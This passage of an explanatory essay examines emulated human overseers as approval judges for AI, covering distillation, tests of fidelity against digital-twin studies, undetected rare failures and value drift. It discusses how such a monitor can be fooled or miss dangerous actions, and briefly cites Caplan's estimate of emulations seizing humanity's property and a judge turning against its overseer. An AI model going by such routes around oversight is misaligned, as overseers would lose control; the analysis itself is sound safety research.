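The critics' argument is therefore strongest against learning rules chosen because they keep the whole emulation talking sensibly. It is much weaker against a formula for synaptic strength that was fitted to thousands of real synapses and is used with a measured connectome.

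### Cheaper networks trained on an emulation

Distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce what a larger one does, might greatly reduce the computation an emulated judge needs. A detailed brain simulation may need up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, while Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ could be enough to match the brain's work. Nobody knows whether distillation could save that much computation and still preserve one person's judgement.

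Each session would provide far more training data if the small network learned from the emulation's neural activity rather than its ratings. In a four-hour session, the emulation's 86 billion neurons would fire more than 10¹⁵ times, even at one spike per neuron per second. Builders could use this activity to train a replacement for each brain region. A single rating on a ten-point scale contains at most 3.3 bits of information. Collecting 10,000 ratings, one per session, would cost $1.6 billion at the earlier estimate of $160,000 a session. The emulation would also have to live through about four and a half years of subjective time, which raises moral concerns.

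Copying the next few seconds of someone's behaviour is much like ordinary distillation, but copying how their beliefs change over months might require running the emulation for that long.

A network distilled from an emulation's ratings is still a learned predictor, with no parts that engineers can compare with brain tissue. It has better training data than most, because the emulation can rate strange actions as well as familiar ones. The operators can also keep the emulation as a check: the small network could rank 10,000 actions, and the emulation could then rate the top ten for $1.6 million. This would catch a dangerous action that the network had overrated, unless the overseer would also have been fooled. But the emulation would never rate a good action that the network had wrongly ranked below the top ten.

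Some people would skip the scan and train a network only on recordings of brain activity and behaviour, then feed its predictions back into it so that it keeps running. Such a network could learn only what the recordings captured. If a builder had cheated the overseer twenty years earlier and the overseer never thought about it while being recorded, the network would lack that memory, though the memory might affect the overseer's rating of a new builder. Recorders would also miss much of the activity in deep regions that handle pain, hunger and other bodily signals. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that a reconstruction from very few neurons can differ greatly from the original activity, even when the equations governing that activity are known.

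### Using untrustworthy emulations to build better ones

Incomplete emulations may be useful long before they are trustworthy. *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (Shulman, 2012) suggests that early emulations might loosely resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" that people had gradually altered to improve their performance. A company or government that waited for trustworthy emulations would risk falling far behind its competitors, and the longer the wait, the more likely someone would use untrustworthy ones widely.

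Shulman proposes using these early emulations, under human supervision, to help develop trustworthy ones. He argues that they could greatly speed up the research even though supervision would slow them down. If people have to do a fraction f of the work at normal speed and emulations do the rest s times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{f+\dfrac{1-f}{s}}$$

With emulations running a hundred times faster than humans, the work would go about 50 times faster if people did 1% of it and about 9 times faster if they did 10%. Either would be a large gain, but the hundredfold speed assumes far better hardware than the estimates given earlier. The proposal also works best on research whose results people can check, such as a prediction about how a piece of tissue will respond. An emulation's assurance that its successor has good values would be much less useful.

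### Whether partial emulations would speed up AI

The critics of gap-filling also fear that brain emulation research would help AI companies long before it emulated a whole human brain. Progress would be gradual, because some brain areas, cell types and processes are easier to study than others. Anyone close to emulating a human would therefore already know how to emulate useful parts of a brain. Someone else could enlarge an emulated mouse cortex and train it to do things no mouse can do. The resulting AI would be powerful but lack a human's values.

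On this view, solving almost all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be bad, and most projects would stop somewhere in that range. Keeping everything secret until the end is unlikely to work for such a large project. Builders also couldn't copy a brain without understanding it, since they would need small test models and shortcuts along the way. The critics acknowledge that neuroscience doesn't seem to have contributed much to AI so far, but they attribute this to how little of the brain anyone can yet emulate.

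Byrnes agrees that a project to build true human emulations would probably create dangerous capabilities first, but he supports mapping whole brains. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues that a map of the cortex mostly shows what a brain has learned, not how it learns, and that researchers already have a lot of data about the cortex. A whole-brain map would be much more useful for understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem, where hundreds of circuits do specialised jobs. It would therefore help people understand human drives more than it would help them build powerful AI. Byrnes also sees little danger in a low-fidelity emulation that can't figure out anything new, because language models can already apply existing knowledge.

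The critics are unsure about connectomics on its own, but worry that publishing a mouse connectome would make it easier to emulate the mouse's cortex. They also put more weight than Byrnes on delaying AI, while he is more willing to accept a small risk of speeding it up in exchange for progress on safety. In *Whole brain emulation*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours is also unsure whether speeding up emulation would be good overall.

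Detailed brain models could speed up AI development, but the effect may be small for now because AI is already advancing quickly without them. By one rough estimate, spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The worry is more serious if governments halt AI development, which is also when emulations would be most useful. Emulation researchers might then discover the methods that the halt was meant to keep out of use.

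### A frozen judge for simple questions

A frozen emulation avoids some of these problems because it contains no trained learning rule. It can't learn different values over time, and it would probably add little to existing AI capabilities. The operators would reset an emulated judge after each session anyway, so plasticity matters only while the judge considers the question.

That may not matter much for the choice between the plumber and the dentist. The overseer could read the message, think about the tooth and give a rating within two minutes. At $40,000 an hour, a two-minute session would cost about $1,300, and probably less for a frozen emulation, which needs no memory for learning. The frozen emulation would still need an accurate scan and accurate equations for everything that happens in those two minutes.

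Harder questions would require notes. Dalrymple thinks a frozen emulation might be enough if "factored cognition" works, meaning that people can split a hard problem into small pieces and solve each without remembering the others. He is very uncertain whether factored cognition works. The emulation could list what a storage account contains in one session, look for other copies of the photographs in another, and read both sets of notes in a later session to rate the proposal to cancel.

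If the operators divided a four-hour investigation into 48 five-minute pieces, and each piece had a 2% chance of losing the crucial fact, the fact would survive all 48 only 38% of the time (0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38). Running every piece three times and keeping the majority answer would raise this to about 94% if the errors were independent, but it wouldn't help if five minutes was too short to see why the fact mattered.

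The frozen judge would therefore need to be able to answer that a question requires longer thought, so that the operators could pass it to a person. Otherwise, a judge with very little time might approve bad proposals or reject almost everything. Even this option would fail for a question that only looks simple, such as whether to cancel the storage account. The operators could reduce that danger by having a person review every proposal to delete something permanently, however highly the judge rated it.

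## How an emulated judge could be tested

An accurate emulation would be of little use if nobody could tell it was accurate. Tests that check a predictor's answers work the same way and have the same limits for every approval predictor, so any practical advantage an emulation has over a learned predictor must come mostly from evidence about how the emulation works internally.

### Telling the copy from the person

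In his comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano proposed a contest between two AIs. The contest applies a general standard, which is that an adequate model should be hard to tell from the real system by input and output alone. A distinguisher is anyone or anything that tries to tell the model from the real system.

This standard gets round the problem of chaos, because the copy's ratings only have to follow the same pattern as the overseer's. Suppose the ratings of both vary between sessions with a standard deviation σ of 0.2, but the copy's are higher by δ = 0.1 on average. A distinguisher sees two lists of ratings for the same n actions and knows from earlier copies that they tend to rate too high. If it picks the list with the higher average, it will be right with probability

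$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 64% for one action, 92% for 16 and 98% for 32.

A distinguisher that didn't know what to look for would do worse. Christiano expected Yudkowsky to doubt that anyone could count on a distinguisher to find the important differences, and that doubt is reasonable when errors are rare. If the copy misjudges only one kind of action, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 actions, a random list of 32 actions has about a 0.3% chance of including an example. A clever distinguisher would have to guess which questions to ask.

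A weak distinguisher can also make a model look better than it is. *Generating Digital Twins with Multiple Sclerosis Using Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2020) reports that nearly all the simple classifiers trained to tell simulated patient records from real ones did no better than guessing over 36 months of records. But in a separate comparison, the simulated times on a walking test and a peg test were too spread out at early visits. Simple classifiers like these mainly pick up differences in averages, so they can easily miss a difference in spread.

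A very strong distinguisher might reject every copy. Eli, a commenter on Yudkowsky's work, quotes the example that it would be harder to build a program whose play a scholar couldn't tell from the Go master Shuusaku's than to build one that could beat him. If no copy passes, people may still use the best one they have. Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that the outcome then depends on how a system approximates a target it can't reach. A copy may be a good judge even if its spelling gives it away, but it is dangerous if the giveaway is that it trusts strangers too readily. The operators therefore need to know which differences the distinguisher detected, as well as whether it succeeded.

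### The ceiling set by the overseer's own inconsistency

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same moral question twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge, in each of six stories, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, and asked them again about a week later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other.

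How consistently people judge depends heavily on the question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, people departed from their usual choice 12–14% of the time when the case was controversial, and 1% of the time or less when it wasn't. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found inconsistency rates of 6–20% among 404 people, and found that models trained to predict the least consistent people made more errors.

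Testers can allow for a person's inconsistency by dividing the rate at which a predictor matches the person's verdicts by the rate at which the person repeats them. If an overseer repeats a verdict 80% of the time and the emulation matches it 76% of the time, the emulation scores 0.76 / 0.80, or 95%.

That score could describe two very different copies. One might be slightly more erratic than the overseer on every question. The other might be exact on most questions but usually take the opposite side on a fraction x of them. An exact copy matches the overseer 80% of the time, and a reversed one 20% of the time, so

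$$0.8(1-x) + 0.2x = 0.76$$

which gives x = 1/15. A judge that disagrees with the overseer on one question in fifteen could be dangerous if those questions were about medicines. Running the emulation many times on each question would help to separate the two cases, because an erratic copy would give mixed verdicts and a reversed one would mostly give the same wrong verdict.

The ceiling also applies only to a predictor that varies as much as the person does. Suppose the overseer gives their usual verdict on a yes-or-no question with probability p. Two of their verdicts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 80% when p is about 0.89. A predictor that always gave the usual verdict would match the overseer 89% of the time, which is 111% of the ceiling. Testers should therefore compare single sessions of the emulation with single verdicts from the overseer, even if the operators later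 plan to average many sessions.

### What simulated people have scored

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study to use this measure. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched 69% of the participants' answers. The participants matched 81% of their own answers two weeks later, so the simulations reached 85% of that ceiling.

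Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using a newer model and leaving out questions that closely resembled the interview:

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Language model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
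| Smaller model trained further on participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A learned predictor has already reached the 95% in the earlier example, and a guess that uses nothing about the person reaches 75%, so a high share of the ceiling is weak evidence that anyone has copied a particular mind. The simulations also did badly on games played for real money, where none of the language models given personal information predicted choices better than the group's average choice did. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes, Park and colleagues compared recorded answers. They didn't ask judges, let alone close friends, to tell the simulation from the person in conversation.

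Later results are less favorable to simulated people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulations from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their simulations. The simulations were 75% accurate on a measure where random answers score 63%. The same language model scored 73% when given no information about the person. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers averaged only 0.20.

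*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a simulation can look accurate while capturing little about the individual. It splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from that average. In all four datasets it examines, predicting the average for everyone beat the simulation.

In one dataset, where people had answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation in departures was stable rather than noise. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The simulations recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas the person's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Further training on human answers made two models worse at recovering it, though it made one model's predictions vary almost as widely as real people's answers.

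The revised study by Park and colleagues is more encouraging, since its best-informed language model matched the real person more often than it matched a simulation given no information about that person. But some of its survey questions asked for information similar to what the model had been given. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. An approval predictor also has to deal with new subjects, so their results are probably the better guide, although newer models might do better.

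Almost everyone would reject counterfeit medicine, so rejecting it is no evidence that an emulation is a good copy of its overseer. It is still reassuring, because almost everyone would reject many of the worst actions. To test the copy, testers should include questions on which the overseer disagrees with most people, and check that the emulation predicts the overseer's answers better than the average person's answer does. They could also compare the emulation's ratings with a different person's. If the ratings match that person's as well as they match the overseer's, the emulation hasn't captured anything individual about the overseer.

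### Failures too rare for the tests to find

If a predictor fails with probability p on each question, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect result is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A machine that relied on the predictor a million times could act on up to a thousand wrong ratings. The calculation is the same for an emulation and a trained network.

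Each test also needs the overseer's own verdict. At four hours a question, 3,000 verdicts would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Running the emulation once on each question would cost $480 million at the earlier estimate of $160,000 a session.

Even an exact copy would not agree with the overseer every time. If the overseer and the copy each departed from the overseer's usual verdict on 0.5% of easy questions, they would disagree by chance on about 30 questions out of 3,000. One dangerous failure could go unnoticed among those 30, so testers would have to investigate every disagreement by running the emulation again and, if possible, asking the overseer again.

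The bound also assumes that the tests come from the same range of cases as the decisions the predictor will face. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky retells a story, possibly untrue, about a network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It correctly classified 100 photographs kept out of its training, but did no better than chance on the army's own pictures. All the makers' tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Its perfect score was strong evidence about how it would do on more photographs of the same kind, but almost no evidence about tanks on sunny days.

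An emulated judge could pass a misleading test for the same reason. Suppose it overrates proposals to delete something whose importance isn't obvious, like the subscription that held the family's only backup, and that these proposals make up one in 10,000 ordinary household decisions. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen decisions would have a 74% chance of including none of them. Once the judge is in use, a machine searching for highly rated actions may propose such deletions far more often. A comment on Arbital similarly argues that programs that predict human objections from past examples might not match humans in some critical new case, and that this possibility is exactly why humans should stay involved.

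Testers can write unusual cases, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of. If the judge correctly rates 300 varied proposals for hidden deletions, its failure rate on proposals like those is probably below 1%.

### Comparing the emulation's activity with biology

An emulation has parts that correspond to parts of a brain, so engineers can test it in ways that don't depend on choosing the right question. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes testing both neural activity and behaviour. To test neural activity, engineers would compare how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how closely groups of neurons fire together and how they respond to a stimulus. To test behaviour, they would give the emulation tests of memory, planning, language and social understanding, and ask it about personal memories.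 The aim is to match the original person's results, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should also have trouble reading.

Some checks don't need the original brain. Linssen and Koene note that time steps that are too large can make an emulation's neurons fire together artificially. Engineers can test for this by halving the step. If the judge's ratings change, the original step was too large. This check can expose errors in how the computer runs the model, but not anything the scan missed.

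Christiano suggested giving the distinguisher simulated measurements of the brain as well as answers, though he doubted this would help much. It should help detect a systematic error, such as slightly too much serotonin everywhere, because the error would affect many of the billions of spikes available for comparison in one session. It would help less with a fault in a circuit that ordinary questions rarely activate. Engineers also need real recordings for comparison, but the Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) says detailed activity is still difficult to record in living brains.

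Participants in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* suggested first testing the method of making emulations on brain organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an entire organoid while its neurons were firing, then slice it, scan it, build a simulation from the scan and check whether the simulation reproduced the recorded activity. They could repeat this many times to find out which steps went wrong. Organoids don't behave as animals do, so tests of behaviour would still need animals, such as the trained worms described earlier.

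Part of this procedure already exists for mice. The Carboncopies Foundation describes a project in which researchers recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched moving images, then sectioned the same cubic millimetre of tissue, mapped its wiring and matched the recordings to the mapped neurons. Researchers can therefore test a model built from the map against that animal's recorded activity. The foundation is also creating artificial brains in software so that researchers can apply their reconstruction methods to simulated scans and compare the results with a known right answer. These tests are easier to score than tests on tissue, but a method could pass them and still miss something that only real brains contain.

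According to the foundation, at the end of 2025 no one had a validated working model of any brain or had won a $100,000 prize for reading a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses.

A good match can be misleading here too. One participant in the uploading discussion worried that researchers would keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data very well. Almost any network of neurons with feedback produces rhythms, so a simulation with the right rhythm may still have the wrong mechanism. Researchers can reduce these risks by choosing the method before they see the recordings and applying it unchanged to new animals.

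The number of animals matters because each one is a single test of the method. If the method accurately emulated all 30 mice in a trial, up to about 10% of further mouse emulations could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. Reducing that to 1% would take about 300 mice. Researchers can't test a learned predictor this way, because it has no biological original whose internal activity it should match, but they can inspect it for signs of bad reasoning with the imperfect tools described earlier. Even for an emulation, Linssen and Koene call a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient."

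### When the overseer can't be asked again

Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so the overseer has to supply every judgement used for comparison before the scan. The makers of a learned predictor can show a surprising rating to the living overseer and ask whether it is right. If an emulated judge gives a surprising rating to an action the overseer never considered, nobody can find out what the overseer would have said. Likewise, a distinguisher can study the copy and work out which question would expose it, but the overseer is no longer alive to answer that question for comparison.

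The overseer's time before the scan is therefore valuable. A year of full-time work, about 2,000 hours, would yield 500 four-hour verdicts. If 100 were repeats to measure the overseer's consistency, a perfect result on the other 400, each on a different question, would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.75%. The testers would also have to hide the answers from the engineers, because an answer used to adjust the emulation can no longer be used to test it.

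A good scan would also preserve the overseer's memory of answering the questions, so the copy could match a verdict by remembering it, even if its judgement had changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the names in their stories between sessions to make them less recognisable, and testers could do the same with the emulation. They could also collect the answers years before the scan, but the overseer might change their mind in that time. Keswani and colleagues found that, even over two weeks, predictions for their least consistent participants tended to get worse as the training answers aged.

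Becoming an emulation might also change someone's needs and goals. Linssen and Koene suggest testing immediately after the upload, before such changes build up, and operators could do this at any time by restoring the saved state. If the copy still disagreed with the recorded verdicts, the operators might not know whether the scan was poor or an accurate copy was reacting to its new situation. The emulated judge's rating would be wrong in either case, but only in the first would they need a better scan.

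The overseer's family and friends could still question the emulation about new cases. They might notice that it had become callous or reckless, and they could ask about things no one had thought to record. But they would have to predict the overseer's approval themselves, and couldn't tell whether the overseer would have rated a risky investment 0.6 or 0.8.

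## Whether values drift when an emulation runs fast or for a long time

An emulation that gives the same ratings as the overseer on its first day may give different ones a year later. Value drift means that an emulation's values move away from the scanned person's over time. It has at least four possible causes, all of which can act even when the emulation runs at normal human speed.

| Cause | Example | What a higher speed adds |
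|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experience | A judge that reads about hundreds of frauds comes to distrust everyone | The change arrives sooner by the clock |
| Isolation and the strangeness of being an emulation | A judge that talks only to its operators stops caring about a family it will never meet | Other people seem slower, so conversation gets harder |
| Errors in the modelled rules of learning | Upsetting memories fade too slowly, and the judge becomes fearful | The change arrives sooner by the clock |
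| Deliberate self-modification | A judge turns down its own anxiety to concentrate better, then underrates risks | More can happen before a person checks |

Errors in how an emulation learns are the least like anything in ordinary life, though the 2026 memo that estimated the cost of emulation compares their likely effect to long-term drug use. The emulation would still be recognisable, but its emotional control and personality would change along with its learning. It might also enter states that no living brain can reach. People store memories badly without sleep, so an emulation that runs for weeks also needs a good model of sleep. A frozen emulation avoids these problems because it doesn't learn.

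Self-modification is the easiest cause of drift to prevent, since operators can deny the emulation access to its own software. In *The Age of Em* (2016), an economist's forecast of a world in which brain emulations do most of the work, Robin Hanson expects only a limited set of useful changes to emulated minds, because he thinks brains will remain poorly understood. Even a small change could still affect an emulation's judgments. A single dose of the antidepressant citalopram changed how much money volunteers would give up to spare a stranger pain.

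### How much experience fits into a year

An emulation that runs ten times as fast as a person for a year has ten years of experience.

| Speed compared with a person | Clock time for a four-hour session | Experience in one clock year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/120 (the Fudan simulation) | 20 days | 3 days |
| 1 | 4 hours | 1 year |
| 5 | 48 minutes | 5 years |
| 10 | 24 minutes | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 14.4 seconds | 1,000 years |

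The memo puts the ceiling at about five times normal speed on current hardware. Every chip has to finish each tenth-of-a-millisecond step and exchange signals with the others before any of them can begin the next. At N times normal speed, the time available for each step is

$$\frac{100}{N}\ \text{microseconds}$$

If 20,000 chips share the brain, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to do the arithmetic for each step. At five times normal speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds for communication. At ten times normal speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone.

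Adding chips would speed up the arithmetic but make the emulation more expensive. It wouldn't help much near a hundred times normal speed, because each step then lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and come back. Going faster would require a different kind of computer.

Older discussions assumed such computers. Salamon's example used emulations running a thousand times faster than people, and Hanson treats that as the typical speed. He expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. If he is right about future hardware, the memo's speed limit is temporary. But a judge built with today's chips would gain five years of experience in a year of continuous running.

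This difference affects how isolated the emulation would be. If the overseer's sister takes a minute to answer a question, the emulation waits five minutes at five times normal speed and almost 17 hours at a thousand times. Operators could pause it until she replies, but it would still notice that the conversation took very little of its life and a great deal of hers. Hanson's emulations avoid loneliness by living among others of similar speed. A single emulation used as a judge would not have that company unless its operators ran more copies.

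Hanson also expects emulated minds to age, even without bodies that wear out. He argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become inflexible with experience. Within a few subjective centuries, an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. It would experience three centuries in about 110 days at a thousand times normal speed, or in 60 years at five times normal speed.

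This forecast rests on analogy, since nobody has observed a mind of that age. A rigid judge might keep the overseer's values and still misjudge a kind of action that didn't exist when its habits formed, so rigidity isn't quite the same as value drift. Hanson also expects older emulations to be more trusting, agreeable and conscientious than young ones, and to lie less. Those changes may be improvements, but a judge that had become more trusting than its overseer would overrate proposals from strangers.

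### How much people change over decades

Long-term studies show how much ordinary experience can change people. Most report a correlation between the same people's scores at two times. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 means the early scores don't help predict the later ones.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. In each of seven surveys, participants reported how much they cared about nine values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys and 0.44 over the full 12 years. Most of the drop from 1 appears within a year or two, and the correlation then falls slowly, so much of the drop is probably noise in the questionnaire. If real change happens at a constant rate,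 removing the noise gives a correlation of about 0.8 over 12 years.

Some people's values can change a great deal even when the average changes little. Leijen and colleagues also compared each participant's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The correlation between the two rankings was above 0.70 for half the participants, but below 0.47 for a quarter. The youngest generation changed most.

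Some of the change is similar across people. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German studies, lasting 18 and 26 years, one of peace activists and one of the general population. They found that people's values kept changing up to the age of 40. People came to care more about others and about security and tradition, and less about power and success. A judge scanned at 25 and run for 15 subjective years might therefore become more cautious than the person who was scanned, even if the emulation worked perfectly.

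Studies have tracked personality for longer. *Personality over time* (Replication Index, 2021) estimates a correlation of 0.96 between personality one year and the next, which would fall to about 0.65 after ten years if people changed at a constant rate. The table compares that rate with the results of *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) and of the three longer studies conducted or reviewed in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016).

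| Interval | People | Correlations found | Correlation at the constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 1,110 adults of Mexican origin | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 30 years | 99 men, aged 77 on average at the end | 0.28 to 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 45 years | Harvard graduates, from about 22 to 67 | 0.19 to 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 63 years | 174 Scots, from about 14 to 77 | None clearly above zero | 0.08 |

The last row exaggerates the change because different people did the rating at each age. Teachers rated the Scots at 14, while at 77 the Scots rated themselves and were also rated by someone who knew them well. When Harris and colleagues allowed for differences between raters, they found that steadiness of mood had persisted to some extent.

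Correlations also miss any change that everybody shares. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people to find how average scores change with age. The averages for five broad traits moved by only 0.017 to 0.026 standard deviations a year, but average extraversion was 0.78 standard deviations lower at 90 than at 15. In a separate survey, 887 Americans on average rated these traits as among the most stable things about a person. An operator who relied on intuition to decide how long a judge could safely run might also underestimate how much it would change.

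A thousand subjective hours is about six weeks. At the rates in these studies, average traits would move by less than 0.003 standard deviations in that time, and the correlation between a group's personality scores before and after would be above 0.99. Drift from ordinary experience is therefore a minor worry for a run of that length, unless the work is unusually upsetting or persuasive, but it becomes a serious one over decades. Hanson's typical emulation would live through a thousand years in one clock year, and there is no human evidence about drift over that long a span.

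Evidence is thin even on how people's values change over decades. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (which uses the same Dutch survey over 11 years) identifies only the German and Dutch projects as studies that follow adults' values over a large part of life. Most other studies lasted between three months and three years.

These results also may not apply to emulations. Leijen and colleagues list three likely sources of change in adults' values: events in society, physical decline, and personal events such as becoming a parent or retiring. An emulation in a simulated study would have no physical decline and few personal events, so its values might change less than a living person's. But becoming an emulation would itself be a very large personal event, and an emulation might not learn the way a person does.

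### What isolation does

Studies of prolonged isolation have mostly measured mood, sleep and conflict, not values. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* (Basner et al., 2014) describes six men who spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow. Two showed no disturbance or distress, while another reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks. The crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with one another.

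Like mission control, an emulated judge's operators would decide what the judge could see and do, but would not share its life. If the judge came to resent them, it might rate their proposals unfairly, even if it still cared about the overseer. At five times normal speed, the judge would experience 520 days of this in 104 calendar days.

O'Keefe and colleagues reported milder effects from solitary confinement in 2010. They followed about 250 male prisoners in Colorado for a year and found that, on average, those in solitary did not deteriorate, though other researchers strongly disputed the study's methods. Both studies suggest that people differ greatly in how they respond to isolation, but six volunteers and a few hundred prisoners can't show how someone would respond to losing their body and all prospect of going home.

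Hanson, however, expects emulations in unusual situations to be especially loyal and reliable, because they would suspect that someone was testing them in a simulation. That depends on the emulation believing that good behaviour will be rewarded, and a judge that expects to be deleted in four hours has less reason to care about passing a test.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

An emulation could also reason its way to different priorities. In his Arbital essay on approval-directed agents, Christiano considers this danger particularly severe for his earlier mathematical definition of a goal, which involves "a truly outlandish process of reflection".

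He thinks the problem is much less severe for approval ratings, which can come from the few hours at a desk that he proposed. Such a short session would stay close to ordinary life. Its answer would also be easier to predict, and the person would have less time to explore unanticipated lines of thought.

Ease of prediction matters less for an emulation, because it can do the thinking itself. But short sessions also make the emulation easier to test, since a living overseer can spend four hours on a question before the scan, but not a century.

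The drawback is that some good changes of mind take longer. People have given up cruel practices after years of argument, when a single afternoon of it would not have persuaded them. An overseer who wants that kind of judgement has to accept some risk that long reflection will lead to bad values instead.

### One run of 1,000 hours or 250 short sessions

Suppose the operators can afford 1,000 subjective hours, which would cost about $40 million at normal speed. They could run the judge continuously, or give it 250 four-hour sessions and reset it after each one. How much the choice matters depends on whether the judge's values drift randomly or steadily in one direction.

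If each hour moves the judge's ratings by a typical random amount s, some of the movements cancel. Their variances add, so the typical total after t hours is s√t. If each hour also moves the ratings by a fixed amount b in the same direction, nothing cancels and the total is bt. The typical error from both together is

$$\sqrt{s^2 t + b^2 t^2}$$

Let s be 0.002 and b be 0.0002, on a scale from 0 to 1.

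| Hours since the saved state | Random change | Steady change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.2 |

In the first hour, the steady change is a tenth as large as the random change and would be very hard to detect. By the end of the long run, it is three times as large as the random change. The long run ends with 250 times as much steady change as a four-hour session, but only about 16 times as much random change. A small, consistent fault in the learning rules is therefore more dangerous over a long run than a larger but erratic one.

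The square-root rule may overestimate random change in people. Replication Index's *Open SOEP* (2019) cites an estimate that about 70% of the variation that personality tests measure reliably comes from stable traits. If so, people vary around a fairly fixed point instead of moving ever further from where they began. An emulation might inherit this tendency, but it might not if the tendency depends on having a body, on friends who expect a person to stay the same, or on biological processes that the modellers left out.

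Drift can also happen suddenly. In Econlib's *The Age of Em* (2016), Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected to Hanson's hope that emulations would leave ordinary humans alone. He argued that even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, so many generations would pass in a human year that the annual chance would be around 40%. That figure implies roughly 100 generations a year. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a reassurance.

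The same arithmetic applies to a single judge. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance in every four hours that the judge turns against its overseer, and that without a reset it never turns back. Over 250 such periods, the chance that this happens at least once is

$$1 - 0.999^{250} \approx 22\%$$

The chance that the emulation's values shift at least once in the 250 periods is 22% with or without resets. Without resets, every rating after the shift is suspect, which spoils about 29 of the periods on average. With resets, each bad session ends after four hours, and the average number of spoiled periods is 0.25.

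This advantage disappears if the cause is in the saved state or the question. If an argument about simulated worlds would persuade the judge that nothing outside its computer matters, it will persuade all 250 copies that hear it.

During a long run, operators could check for drift by copying the judge every hundred hours, asking the copy some standard questions, and deleting it so that the main run never learned the questions. With the variation between sessions assumed earlier, detecting a shift of 0.05 on one question would take about 128 two-minute runs and cost about $170,000. If they found drift, the operators could return to the last saved state that gave the original ratings. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes. At today's storage prices, each copy would cost about $70,000 a month to keep, so one a day is more realistic.

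### What the judge loses in a reset

A reset removes useful learning along with the drift. If a case file takes three hours to read, a judge that is reset every four hours has one hour per session to think about it. Over 250 sessions, it would spend 750 hours reading the file, whereas in a continuous run of the same 1,000 hours it would read the file once and have 997 hours left.

Shulman suggested saving the emulation after it has read the file. This avoids the repetition, but every later session then starts from a slightly older mind. Three hours of reading would add little drift, but if the judge needed 500 hours of training in accountancy, the steady change in the example would reach 0.1 before it heard its first question. It would be safer for the living overseer to learn accountancy before the scan.

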